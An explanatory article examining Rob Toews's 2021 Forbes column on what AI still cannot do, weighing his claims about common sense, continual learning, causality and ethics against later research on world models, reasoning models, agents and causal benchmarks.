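# Rob Toews on the limits of AI: common sense, causality and reasoning

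## Toews's 2021 list and what he meant by a limit

Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests in artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and writes a regular column about AI for Forbes. His June 2021 column, "What Artificial Intelligence Still Can't Do", lists four human abilities that he thought mainstream AI lacked at the time: using common sense, learning continuously, understanding cause and effect, and reasoning ethically. The column came out about a year after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then the largest language model, and about a year and a half before ChatGPT brought such models to the general public.

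### Career and interests

Toews is an investor with an undergraduate degree from Stanford and law and business degrees from Harvard. According to *Rob Toews*, Radical Ventures' profile of him, he started at the consultancy Bain & Company, worked on autonomous-vehicle policy in the Obama White House, and then helped lead the strategy team at Zoox, a self-driving car company that Amazon bought for $1.3 billion. He is not an AI researcher, and the 2021 column relies heavily on quotations from people who are.

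Toews did not yet work for Radical when he wrote the column. The venture firm NFX's investor directory lists him as a principal at Highland Capital Partners from 2019 to 2021, and he led Highland's AI investments. His move became public on September 20, 2021, three months after the column, when Balakrishnan (2021) reported in *Radical Ventures expands to San Francisco with new partner* that Radical had hired him as its first partner in the Bay Area. *Radical Ventures expands leadership team, adds first Investment Partner* (Jacobs), the firm's own announcement, mentions the Forbes column among his credentials.

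The date matters because Toews quotes Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, on the weakness of language models at commonsense reasoning. Cohere, a Toronto company, builds such models, and Radical owned part of it at the time. Jacobs calls it a Radical portfolio company as of May 2021 in *Cohere raises $40 million Series A financing*, and in a later press release from the pension investor PSP Investments he dates the firm's backing to "day one". Highland does not appear to have invested in Cohere. It is not among the other investors Jacobs names in September 2021, who include Index Ventures, Section 32 and several well-known researchers. Cohere is also missing from the Highland deals on Toews's profile, which are Domino Data Lab, Eko, Idelic and StackRox. So is Lilt, a translation company whose chief executive he quotes on continuous learning. Neither list is complete (Jacobs's ends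 in "among others", and the profile covers only deals that Toews himself backed), so Highland may have had a small stake in either company. But most likely Toews had no financial interest in Cohere in June 2021 and joined a firm that did soon afterwards. In any case, Gomez's remark concedes a weakness in the kind of product Cohere was selling.

His later writing needs more care on this point. A later Radical Ventures newsletter post promoted both Cohere's platform and Toews's Forbes column. NFX now lists him as a director or observer on the boards of about ten AI and technology companies. Three of them, Generalist, Nabla Bio and Yutori, appear in his review of 2025, the first two as evidence that one of his predictions had come true. The sums have also grown. *Radical Ventures launches Canada's largest VC fund with $1-billion USD first close* (Nichols, 2026) reported in September 2026 that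 Canadian pension funds and banks were backing a new Radical fund for late-stage AI companies.

In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025), Toews marked five of his ten predictions for that year right and five wrong.

### Neural networks, and GPT-3 as it stood in 2021

Nearly everything on Toews's list concerns neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. (Engineers also call the weights "parameters" and usually measure a model's size by how many it has.) The network learns to recognize a cat or finish a sentence from examples, without anyone writing rules for the task. During training, a program feeds it examples, measures how far its output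 is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. People then use the finished model in a phase called inference, during which the weights stay the same whatever input the model receives.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words so far, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, it produces a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every next word or fragment of a word):

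$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the words that came next in the training text as probable as possible, in practice by maximizing the sum of $\log p$ over the whole text. To write something, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The formula has no term for truth, causes or morals, so any grasp of them a language model has must arise as a by-product of predicting text well. In 2021, Toews doubted that it could arise that way.

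Toews had GPT-3 in mind. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected outside users that July, as MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. It had 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, according to figures that Mind Matters (2020) reprinted from the Independent. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of short essays by him, Zimmermann and colleagues, that GPT-3 contained "no major new technology" and was basically GPT-2 scaled up. Both models used the transformer, a network design from 2017 that Gomez co-invented.

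The original GPT-3 also lacked the further training to follow instructions that later chatbots all received. It continued whatever text it was given, so a user who wanted an answer had to write something that an answer would naturally follow. The quality of the reply depended a good deal on how well the user did this. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the excitement was excessive, and Mind Matters welcomed his remark as a return to reality.

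### An inventory of challenges

Toews opens the column by noting that AI could already write poetry, produce images and music, make some diagnoses more accurately than a doctor, and predict how proteins fold. He then turns to what he calls its "fundamental limitations" compared with human thought. He treats these as a list of problems for researchers to work on, whereas critics, he writes, treat them as evidence that the pursuit of AI is misguided or has failed. He adds that promising work was under way in all four areas.

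He explains each gap and gives examples. He argues that people have common sense because they form lasting mental representations of objects, places and other people, so they know without being told that a toaster is heavier than a pencil. Deep neural networks (those with many layers), he says, form no such representations and rely on statistical relationships in their data. He doesn't think the problem can be solved by writing the knowledge down by hand, which the Cyc project had been attempting since 1984. He quotes Gomez, who expected a solution to come first from systems that were "in some way hybrid", and so not from a transformer alone.

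The limit on continuous learning comes from how models are trained. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can absorb new information only if its developers retrain it offline and release it again, whereas people learn while they act. Toews's example is a robot on a distant planet, which would have to adjust to conditions its designers never foresaw. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite old abilities.

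On cause and effect, he describes machine learning as a tool for finding correlations. Given the right data, a model will detect that roosters crow at sunrise, but it cannot determine which causes the other. He takes this argument from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that associations alone can never answer questions about interventions. On ethics, he begins with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users provoked into racist abuse in 2016. He calls Tay amoral because it had no conception of right and wrong. This leads him to the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that shares human values and reliably acts on them.

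Toews gives stronger evidence of progress on some limits than on others. For continuous learning, he cites a commercial product, Lilt's translation system, which updated its model whenever a human reviewer corrected it. For ethics, he describes inverse reinforcement learning, a research method in which a program watches what people do and infers what they value, though he also says that nobody knows how to build a machine with a moral compass. For common sense, he mentions recent attempts with transformers in a single sentence and judges the problem "far from solved". For causality, he offers little more than the names of eminent researchers who had taken an interest. His optimism was therefore based partly on a general confidence in the field.

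### Dreyfus, and three senses of "limit"

The column's title deliberately echoes a book by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI. The book first appeared in 1972 as *What Computers Can't Do* and became *What Computers Still Can't Do* in the 1992 edition. Dreyfus was writing about programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, the method by which most researchers then hoped to produce intelligence. He argued that human skill depends on an unstated sense of the situation, which people get from their bodies, goals and culture. He thought no one could spell out this sense as facts and rules.

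Readers disagreed about how strong a claim this was. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, took Dreyfus to be showing on general philosophical grounds that machine intelligence was impossible. Dreyfus protested in a letter to the magazine that he had explicitly denied offering "a proof of impossibility". He wrote that he had described a pattern in the failures of AI and given reasons to expect them at just the points where they occurred. He even granted that someone might build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like those of a human being. Twenty years later, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) repeated that the failure of rule-based AI did not prove it impossible, though he thought the research programme had reached a dead end. The stronger reading survives in the blurb for the 1992 edition at Penguin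 Random House (1992), which still describes the book as a manifesto on the "inherent inability" of disembodied machines to mimic higher mental functions.

The quarrel arose because "AI can't do this" has at least three meanings, and different evidence counts against each.

A limit can mean something that is impossible in principle for a machine of any design. One machine that did it would refute the claim, unless the claim concerns something other than performance. Mind Matters (2021), a Discovery Institute site that is sceptical of machine intelligence, makes a claim of this other kind about neural networks that forget. It accepts that the proposed remedies "may very well work" but maintains that the limitation is fundamental, because there is no one inside the machine to do the remembering. That is a claim about minds, so no test of memory could count against it.

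A limit can mean that a particular architecture or way of training will never gain a particular ability, however much data and computing power it receives. This was Dreyfus's position on programs made of facts and rules. The startup news site Sifted argued similarly about GPT-3, saying that transformers are good at free association but lack the "slow thinking" people use to check their ideas, and that a sense of reality would require a new type of network. Only success with the same method can refute a claim of this kind, and success with a different method may even support it.

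Saying that AI can't do something can also mean only that it hasn't been done yet. In *What AI Still Can't Do*, a conference talk with the same borrowed title, Dörfler (2021) went back to four predictions that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made in 1957 for the following ten years. A computer did become the world's best chess player, but it took forty years, until 1997. Dörfler judged the rest, including AI discovering and proving an important theorem, to be "nowhere near". AI systems have since proved important theorems, which makes his remark out of date but doesn't show that it was wrong in 2021.

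Toews meant that AI could not yet do these things, not that it never could. Although he used the word "fundamental", he presented the four limits as research challenges and expected the next generation of AI to be more capable on all of them. He hedges his main claim throughout with "today's" and "mainstream". His explanations go further. He says that deep networks do not form mental models, that conventional deep learning does not accommodate open-ended learning, and that machine learning is "at its core a correlative tool". These are claims about the method, and they imply that more of the same would not be enough. He also borrows Dreyfus's argument that no set of written rules could cover every case, and uses it against both Cyc and the idea of keeping a chatbot decent with a list of forbidden words. But the systems he mainly complains about had learned from data without such rules, so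 he needed other arguments against them.

His columns from the year before also show that he had not given up on the method. In "GPT-3 Is Amazing—And Overhyped" (Forbes, July 2020), he admired the model's range but argued that it had no internal representation of what its words meant, an early form of his 2021 complaint about common sense. That October, in a two-part column on the next generation of AI, he named six areas of research that he expected to matter. They included "System 2" reasoning, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought, and the transformer, the design GPT-3 already used.

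So for each item on the 2021 list, Toews was claiming both that the AI of June 2021 could not do it and that the way the AI was built and trained was the reason. If a later transformer, trained in much the same way on more text, reliably answered everyday questions about toasters and pencils, he would have been right that GPT-3 failed but wrong about why. If the same success had required a different kind of system, such as the hybrid that Gomez expected, his explanation would have held up better than his list.

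## Common sense, reliability and reasoning

Toews argued that AI lacks common sense because it has only statistics, while people have lasting mental models. His argument also depends on the claim that the text language models learn from rarely states the obvious, since nobody needs to write down what every four-year-old knows. So networks make basic errors that no person would make.

Toews gives two examples. In the first, a man goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. Any reader asked what the man ate will answer "a steak", although the story never mentions eating, because they know how restaurants work. Toews wrote that the most advanced AI of 2021 struggled with prompts like this. In the second example, a real exchange, the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 whether a toaster or a pencil is heavier, and it answered that the pencil is. Toews's explanation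 was that people can picture both objects, whereas GPT-3 had only text to go on, and the internet evidently contains little discussion of their relative weights.

Current models answer both questions correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Both questions have circulated online with their answers for years, so later models may have been trained on them. The steps of the argument need testing separately.

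### Writing the rules by hand

If text leaves out obvious facts, one remedy is to write them down. Doug Lenat's Cyc project has tried this, with rules such as "you can't be in two places at the same time". By 2017, according to an estimate Toews cites, it had close to 25 million rules and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. He thinks the approach fails because every rule has exceptions, and each exception needs another rule. For example, one of Cyc's rules is that you hold a coffee cup with the open end up, but this doesn't apply if the cup has a lid and a spout, or if the drinker is in orbit.

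Gomez thought that learning from text had the opposite weakness. He told Toews that transformers had trouble learning logical rules in a way that generalized, so he bet on a hybrid. He didn't say what kind, but the word usually means a neural network joined to a component that handles explicit rules. His forecast looks wrong for everyday questions, because the models that now answer them are still transformers, with more data and further training. He was partly right if a transformer that can call a calculator or run a program counts as a hybrid.

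### The GPT-3 tests of 2020

Before Toews wrote, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had tried to document GPT-3's errors. Their paper, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, lists 157 tests from August 2020. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. Each test gave GPT-3 the opening of a little story to continue. Summers-Stay ran most of them twice, once at a setting where the model always picks the most probable next word and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis then judged whether the continuations made sense.

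They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the tests to be hard. They had also tried them out on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded every one it handled well, without recording how many. Some of the tests are near-duplicates, and some of the grading is debatable. For example, they marked one continuation as a failure on the grounds that nobody in a restaurant would ask a neighbour to share a spoon. So the tests show that GPT-3 could fail badly at common sense, but they don't measure how often it did.

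Some of the failures are hard to excuse. Given a prompt about a dining table wider than a doorway, GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. Other failures count against Toews's explanation. In one test, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis point out that the web is full of recipes that mix the two juices, and that a well-known brand sells the mixture, so missing text can't explain this failure. A likelier cause is that the passage reads like the start of a poisoning story, and GPT-3 was built to continue stories.

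In another test, a child is born while the mother is in Barcelona and the father is in Tokyo. GPT-3 put the birth in Barcelona when it was set to pick the most probable words, but in Tokyo when some randomness was added. The network plainly had some information about where babies are born, but it didn't use that information reliably.

### Do networks contain world models?

Researchers have tested Toews's claim that deep networks form no mental models more directly than any other part of his argument. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. After training on 20 million random but legal games, the network's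 top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers permitted only three of the four possible opening moves in the training games and trained the network again, its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Each layer of a running network produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from these numbers. At the best layer, the probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they used the same method on an untrained network.

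A probe can find information that the network itself never uses, so they also changed the activations. Let $x$ be the activations, $p(x)$ the board that the probe reads from them, and $B'$ the same board with one disc flipped. They nudged $x$ repeatedly in the direction that brought the probe's reading closer to $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the two boards and $\alpha$ is the step size. The network's predicted moves then largely followed the altered board, although it had received the same list of moves. This is good evidence that the network used its internal board to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

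In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of the real world, rather than an Othello board, in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed in tens of thousands of place names and fitted a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of its training, but only 36% for landmarks within New York City. When they left out a whole country, the probe tended to put it in the right direction from other countries but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called what they had found "basic ingredients" of a world model, and said that it was not itself a causal model. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reports a newer kind of probe that recovers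 curved maps of time and space from the smallest Llama 2 model, using the same data.

So it is false that deep networks form no internal models. It is more defensible to say that the models may be patchy and that good answers can hide the gaps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips between points in Manhattan. The networks proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could usually identify the intersection they had reached, so by the standards of the Othello work they had learned the map.

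The researchers then tried a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal from there. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for recognizing this. The researchers also drew the street map implied by another network's directions, and it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist.

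The weakness showed up when the network had to handle detours. The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, but that fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns chosen at random, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. A network of the same general design trained on random routes through the city still gave valid directions 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. The same thing happened in Othello, where a network trained on random games could handle surprise moves but one trained on championship games could not.

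This suggests that the kind of model a transformer forms depends a good deal on its training data. Expert games and sensible routes leave out most of the odd situations that would force a network to learn a complete model. Ordinary writing probably leaves them out too, which is similar to Toews's point that text doesn't state the obvious. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every one, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it allowed the same further statements after two differently worded sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is no guide to current models, but it shows that a system can answer perfectly and still have a muddled internal model.

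*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result in physics, which later drew a reply. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very well, and then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a network that had worked out Newton's law of gravity. Instead, the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law, and a different one depending on which solar systems they tested.

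Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. The earlier design had split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which positions were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead fed in plain numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. With those changes, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it learned something like Newton's forces. The architecture could therefore learn the physics, but only after people who already knew the answer had adjusted the set-up.

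A network can also contain a model and not use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites recent work arguing that internal representations may not be available when the network predicts what comes next, and reports that a few worked examples in the prompt help the network use them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes transformers as "often reactive rather than truly predictive". GPT-3's two answers about the baby are consistent with this, since it may have had the right information and not used it.

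### How reasoning models work

A network can make better use of what it already contains by working towards an answer in writing. A model that has to answer the toaster question in a single word has only one pass through its layers to work it out. If it first writes that a pencil weighs a few grams and a toaster a kilogram or more, those words become part of its input and make the comparison easy.

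Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, have extra training to do this well. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text, a phase they call pre-training. They give it a problem $x$ whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. The model writes a series of intermediate steps $z$ and then an answer $y$. It does this many times for the same problem, and because it picks words partly at random, the attempts differ. The program gives each attempt a reward $R$, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training procedure then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the steps in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less so. Over many problems, this raises the average reward:

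$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

During training, steps such as checking a result or dropping a bad approach become more common if they lead to right answers, so nobody has to show the model what good reasoning looks like. After training, the user can get better answers by letting the model write for longer.

The method requires a way to score answers. Scoring is easy in arithmetic but hard for a question like whether a diner would borrow a neighbour's spoon. Developers can use people or other models as judges, but their scores are less dependable.

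In May 2025 Toews told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that the gains from scaling up pre-training had been levelling off. Reasoning models were "very powerful", he said, but "the jury is still out" on whether they offered many more years of progress. He thought models' underlying abilities might no longer be growing as fast as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The chart OpenAI published with o1 gave some reason for doubt. Raising the score from about 33% to about 66% took a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and few companies can afford many such increases.

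Two former OpenAI research leaders disagreed about the same question. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, said that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Bob McGrew, its former head of research, held that transformers, large-scale pre-training and reasoning were already the fundamentals of human-level AI, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

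### Move 37 and the mathematics of 2026

In the summer of 2025, Toews wrote a Forbes column about reinforcement learning, and Radical Ventures excerpted the column in its newsletter. He argued that a model trained on human text may master everything people have written and still produce no new insight, whereas a system that learns by trial and reward is "not bound by human competence or imagination".

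His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, on move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone where centuries of Go wisdom said not to. Most observers took it for a mistake. It turned out to be brilliant, and it changed how experts play. Generative AI had not had a "Move 37 moment", Toews wrote, and it might come within weeks or months, or never. (AlphaGo is a slightly awkward example of learning without human data. The version that beat Lee had first trained on human games and then improved by playing against itself. Reasoning models have a similar history, with human text in place of human games.)

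The moment came in 2026, in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than $n$ itself. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

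Two months later, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a map moves every point of a space according to polynomial formulas, and stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another set of polynomial formulas will undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample takes very little time to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

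Both results contradict what mathematicians expected based on a conjecture, and Move 37 became famous for defying expectations in the same way. They also answer Toews's worry that models built on human text might never go beyond it. It's harder to say whether they support his view of reinforcement learning, since outsiders can't tell how much it contributed compared with better pre-training. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a proof or a counterexample can be checked.

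### Right answers and reliable ones

In 2021 Toews granted that the statistical approach works remarkably well for most tasks, most of the time, but he complained that it was "not entirely reliable". Correct answers alone can't refute this part of his claim, because it is about whether a system still performs when the situation is unusual. The Manhattan networks, for example, gave nearly perfect directions until they had to handle a detour.

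Reliability matters most for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by using software. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. If the errors are independent, its probability of finishing a 100-step task is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, even though it would look excellent in a short demonstration.

Toews predicted that agents which browse the web on a user's behalf would become the next big consumer application in 2025. In December 2025 he marked the prediction wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had launched such products, but few people used them regularly. He wrote that this was mainly because they worked well in demonstrations but not yet reliably or generally enough for everyday use. He thought they might catch on in 2026.

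It largely was, at least for adoption. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* reported that in December OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. But people who set up an account may not rely on the agent every day, and neither company said in its announcement how often its agents get things wrong.

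The Remote Labor Index is a better measure of whether AI agents do the job. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

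That is a very large gain in thirteen months, but the best agent still falls short of the professional standard on most projects. The index also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent scores zero whether it hands in a dull logo or saws a door in half, though only the second failure shows the problem Toews described.

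## Cause and effect, and right and wrong

Toews makes the same kind of argument about causality and ethics. He says a model can fit its data perfectly and still lack something the data doesn't supply, whether that is which event causes which or whether an action is wrong. If he is right, better predictions won't fill either gap. The causal claim is easier to check because a mathematical result supports it.

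### Pearl's three levels

Toews took the causal argument from Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. Both Pearl quotations in Toews's column come from a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. The rooster example is also Pearl's, and appeared in Pearl and Mackenzie's *AI Can't Reason Why* (2018), three years before Toews used it.

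Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association questions are about how likely $y$ is once we have seen $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$. Intervention questions are about how likely $y$ is if someone sets $X$ to $x$, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. Counterfactual questions are about how likely $y$ would have been if $X$ had been $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and the outcome was $y'$. Pearl writes this as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$.

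To show how association differs from intervention, Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a pricing program called Charlie. A drugstore's records show no correlation between the price of toothpaste and sales, so Charlie recommends raising the price, and sales fall. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so the records did not show what happens when only one shop raises its price.

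A few invented numbers make the rooster example exact. Suppose someone notes, at many different moments, whether the sun is rising and whether the rooster is crowing, and finds that $P(\text{sunrise}) = 0.5$, $P(\text{crow} \mid \text{sunrise}) = 0.9$ and $P(\text{crow} \mid \text{no sunrise}) = 0.1$. Then

$$P(\text{sunrise} \mid \text{crow}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

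Suppose instead that crowing makes the sun rise. The rooster crows at random half the time, and the sun rises 90% of the times it crows and 10% of the times it doesn't. Every combination is as common as before: 45% both, 45% neither, 5% crowing without a sunrise, and 5% a sunrise without crowing. Observation alone therefore can't distinguish this case from the previous one.

Prodding a rooster to crow can test whether its crowing causes the sunrise. This is an intervention, which cuts the link between a variable and its usual causes and leaves everything else alone. If the sun causes the crowing, making the rooster crow has no effect on the sun.

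| | The sun causes the crowing | The crowing causes the sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\text{sunrise} \mid \text{crow})$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $P(\text{sunrise} \mid do(\text{crow}))$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Experiments, in turn, don't settle every counterfactual. In the world where crowing works, suppose the rooster crowed one morning and the sun rose. How likely is it that the sun would have risen if the rooster had kept quiet? Experiments can't settle this, because nobody can observe the same morning both with and without a crow. They show that the sun rises in 10% of enforced silences. If it would also have risen after a crow on all those occasions, the answer is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If a crow would have prevented it on all of them, the answer is zero.

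Pearl told Quanta Magazine that the insufficiency of associations is "a mathematical fact, not opinion". He is right about the rooster. With three or more variables, correlations can sometimes reveal the direction of cause and effect, but only with added assumptions. Suppose A and B are unrelated, both correlate with C, there are no hidden variables, and no effects cancel out. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because if C caused them both, they would correlate with each other.

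### What changes when the data is text

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, concluded that learning in a purely statistical mode has "severe theoretical limits". But the underlying result concerns data gathered by observing a system without intervening in it. Language models learn from text, often written by people who had intervened. These people report drug trials, explain why roosters crow, and argue about what would have happened if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. A model can learn the answer to a question about an intervention from such writing, just as it learns the capital of France.

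Pearl accepted this soon after GPT-4 came out. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had had to reconsider his proof, and that the restrictions no longer held "because the data is text". He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the other soldier's shot would have killed him. Pearl still thought ChatGPT had no causal model, and that a user would have to start from scratch with a puzzle of the same structure about, say, inoculations.

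So the mathematics doesn't show that language models are limited to the level of association. Experiments are needed to find out whether the models reason about causes or only repeat what people have written about causes.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Causal Parrots* that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training text. For example, the model would have learned that altitude affects temperature from a source such as Wikipedia, rather than by working it out from measurements. They granted that proving the conjecture would mean tracing the causal facts in the training data, which is hardly feasible.

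Their own tests support it only in part. GPT-3 got 45% of 20 questions right about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but an early version of the questions was already online and may have been in its training data. It also correctly answered all six questions in which the causes were made-up words like "Quab" and "Blaong". Since nobody had written about what a Quab causes, GPT-4 must at least have applied a general pattern to new terms.

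Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, reported far better results. They gave models only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, with no measurements, and asked which causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, 13 points better than earlier methods. It also scored 92% on a set of counterfactual questions. But a model could have done just as well on the first test by repeating what it had read about the variables.

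*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 items that call variables A, B, C and so on instead of using real-world names. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then gives a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list. Only about 15% of the test claims are valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be about 85% accurate. For this reason, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims that a model identifies with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing.

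Models given further training on the task scored well until Jin and colleagues changed how the questions were written. One model's score fell from 95 to 55 when they reworded the claims, and a version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they relabelled the variables backwards from Z. These models had learned surface patterns in the questions, as the parrot objection predicts.

A companion benchmark, CLadder, also from 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions spread over Pearl's three levels. GPT-4 got about 62% of them right, or 70% with a prompt that took it through the steps. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the causal diagram and all the probabilities, so the benchmark tests only whether a model can carry out the calculation.

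### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models did much better on Corr2Cause. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested two without training them on the task. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. When the researchers split the work into four prompts, from finding which variables are linked to checking the claim, the scores rose to 84 and 80. Memorized facts about the world can't explain these scores, since the variables are only letters. But the researchers told the models to follow a standard procedure for causal discovery and listed its steps in the prompts. The results show that the models could carry out causal reasoning, but not whether they would have thought of the method themselves.

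Trappenberg, in *Foundation models are not the brain*, thinks that reasoning models most likely still rely on memorized associations. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) acknowledges that these models have narrowed the gap on questions about interventions, but attributes this to better pattern completion because their scores drop sharply with unfamiliar diagrams and renamed variables. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) notes that current models often get simple spurious correlations right, so its benchmark adds subtler traps such as regression to the mean.

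A more demanding test lets the model find things out for itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik studies how children do this, using a box that lights up and plays music when they put certain objects on it. In *Racing for Cause* (Sandusky, 2024), she says the children always wanted to try the objects themselves, whereas most neural networks get a giant dataset and have to find the structure in it. That contrast has weakened, because an agent that can run code or change a setting can also experiment.

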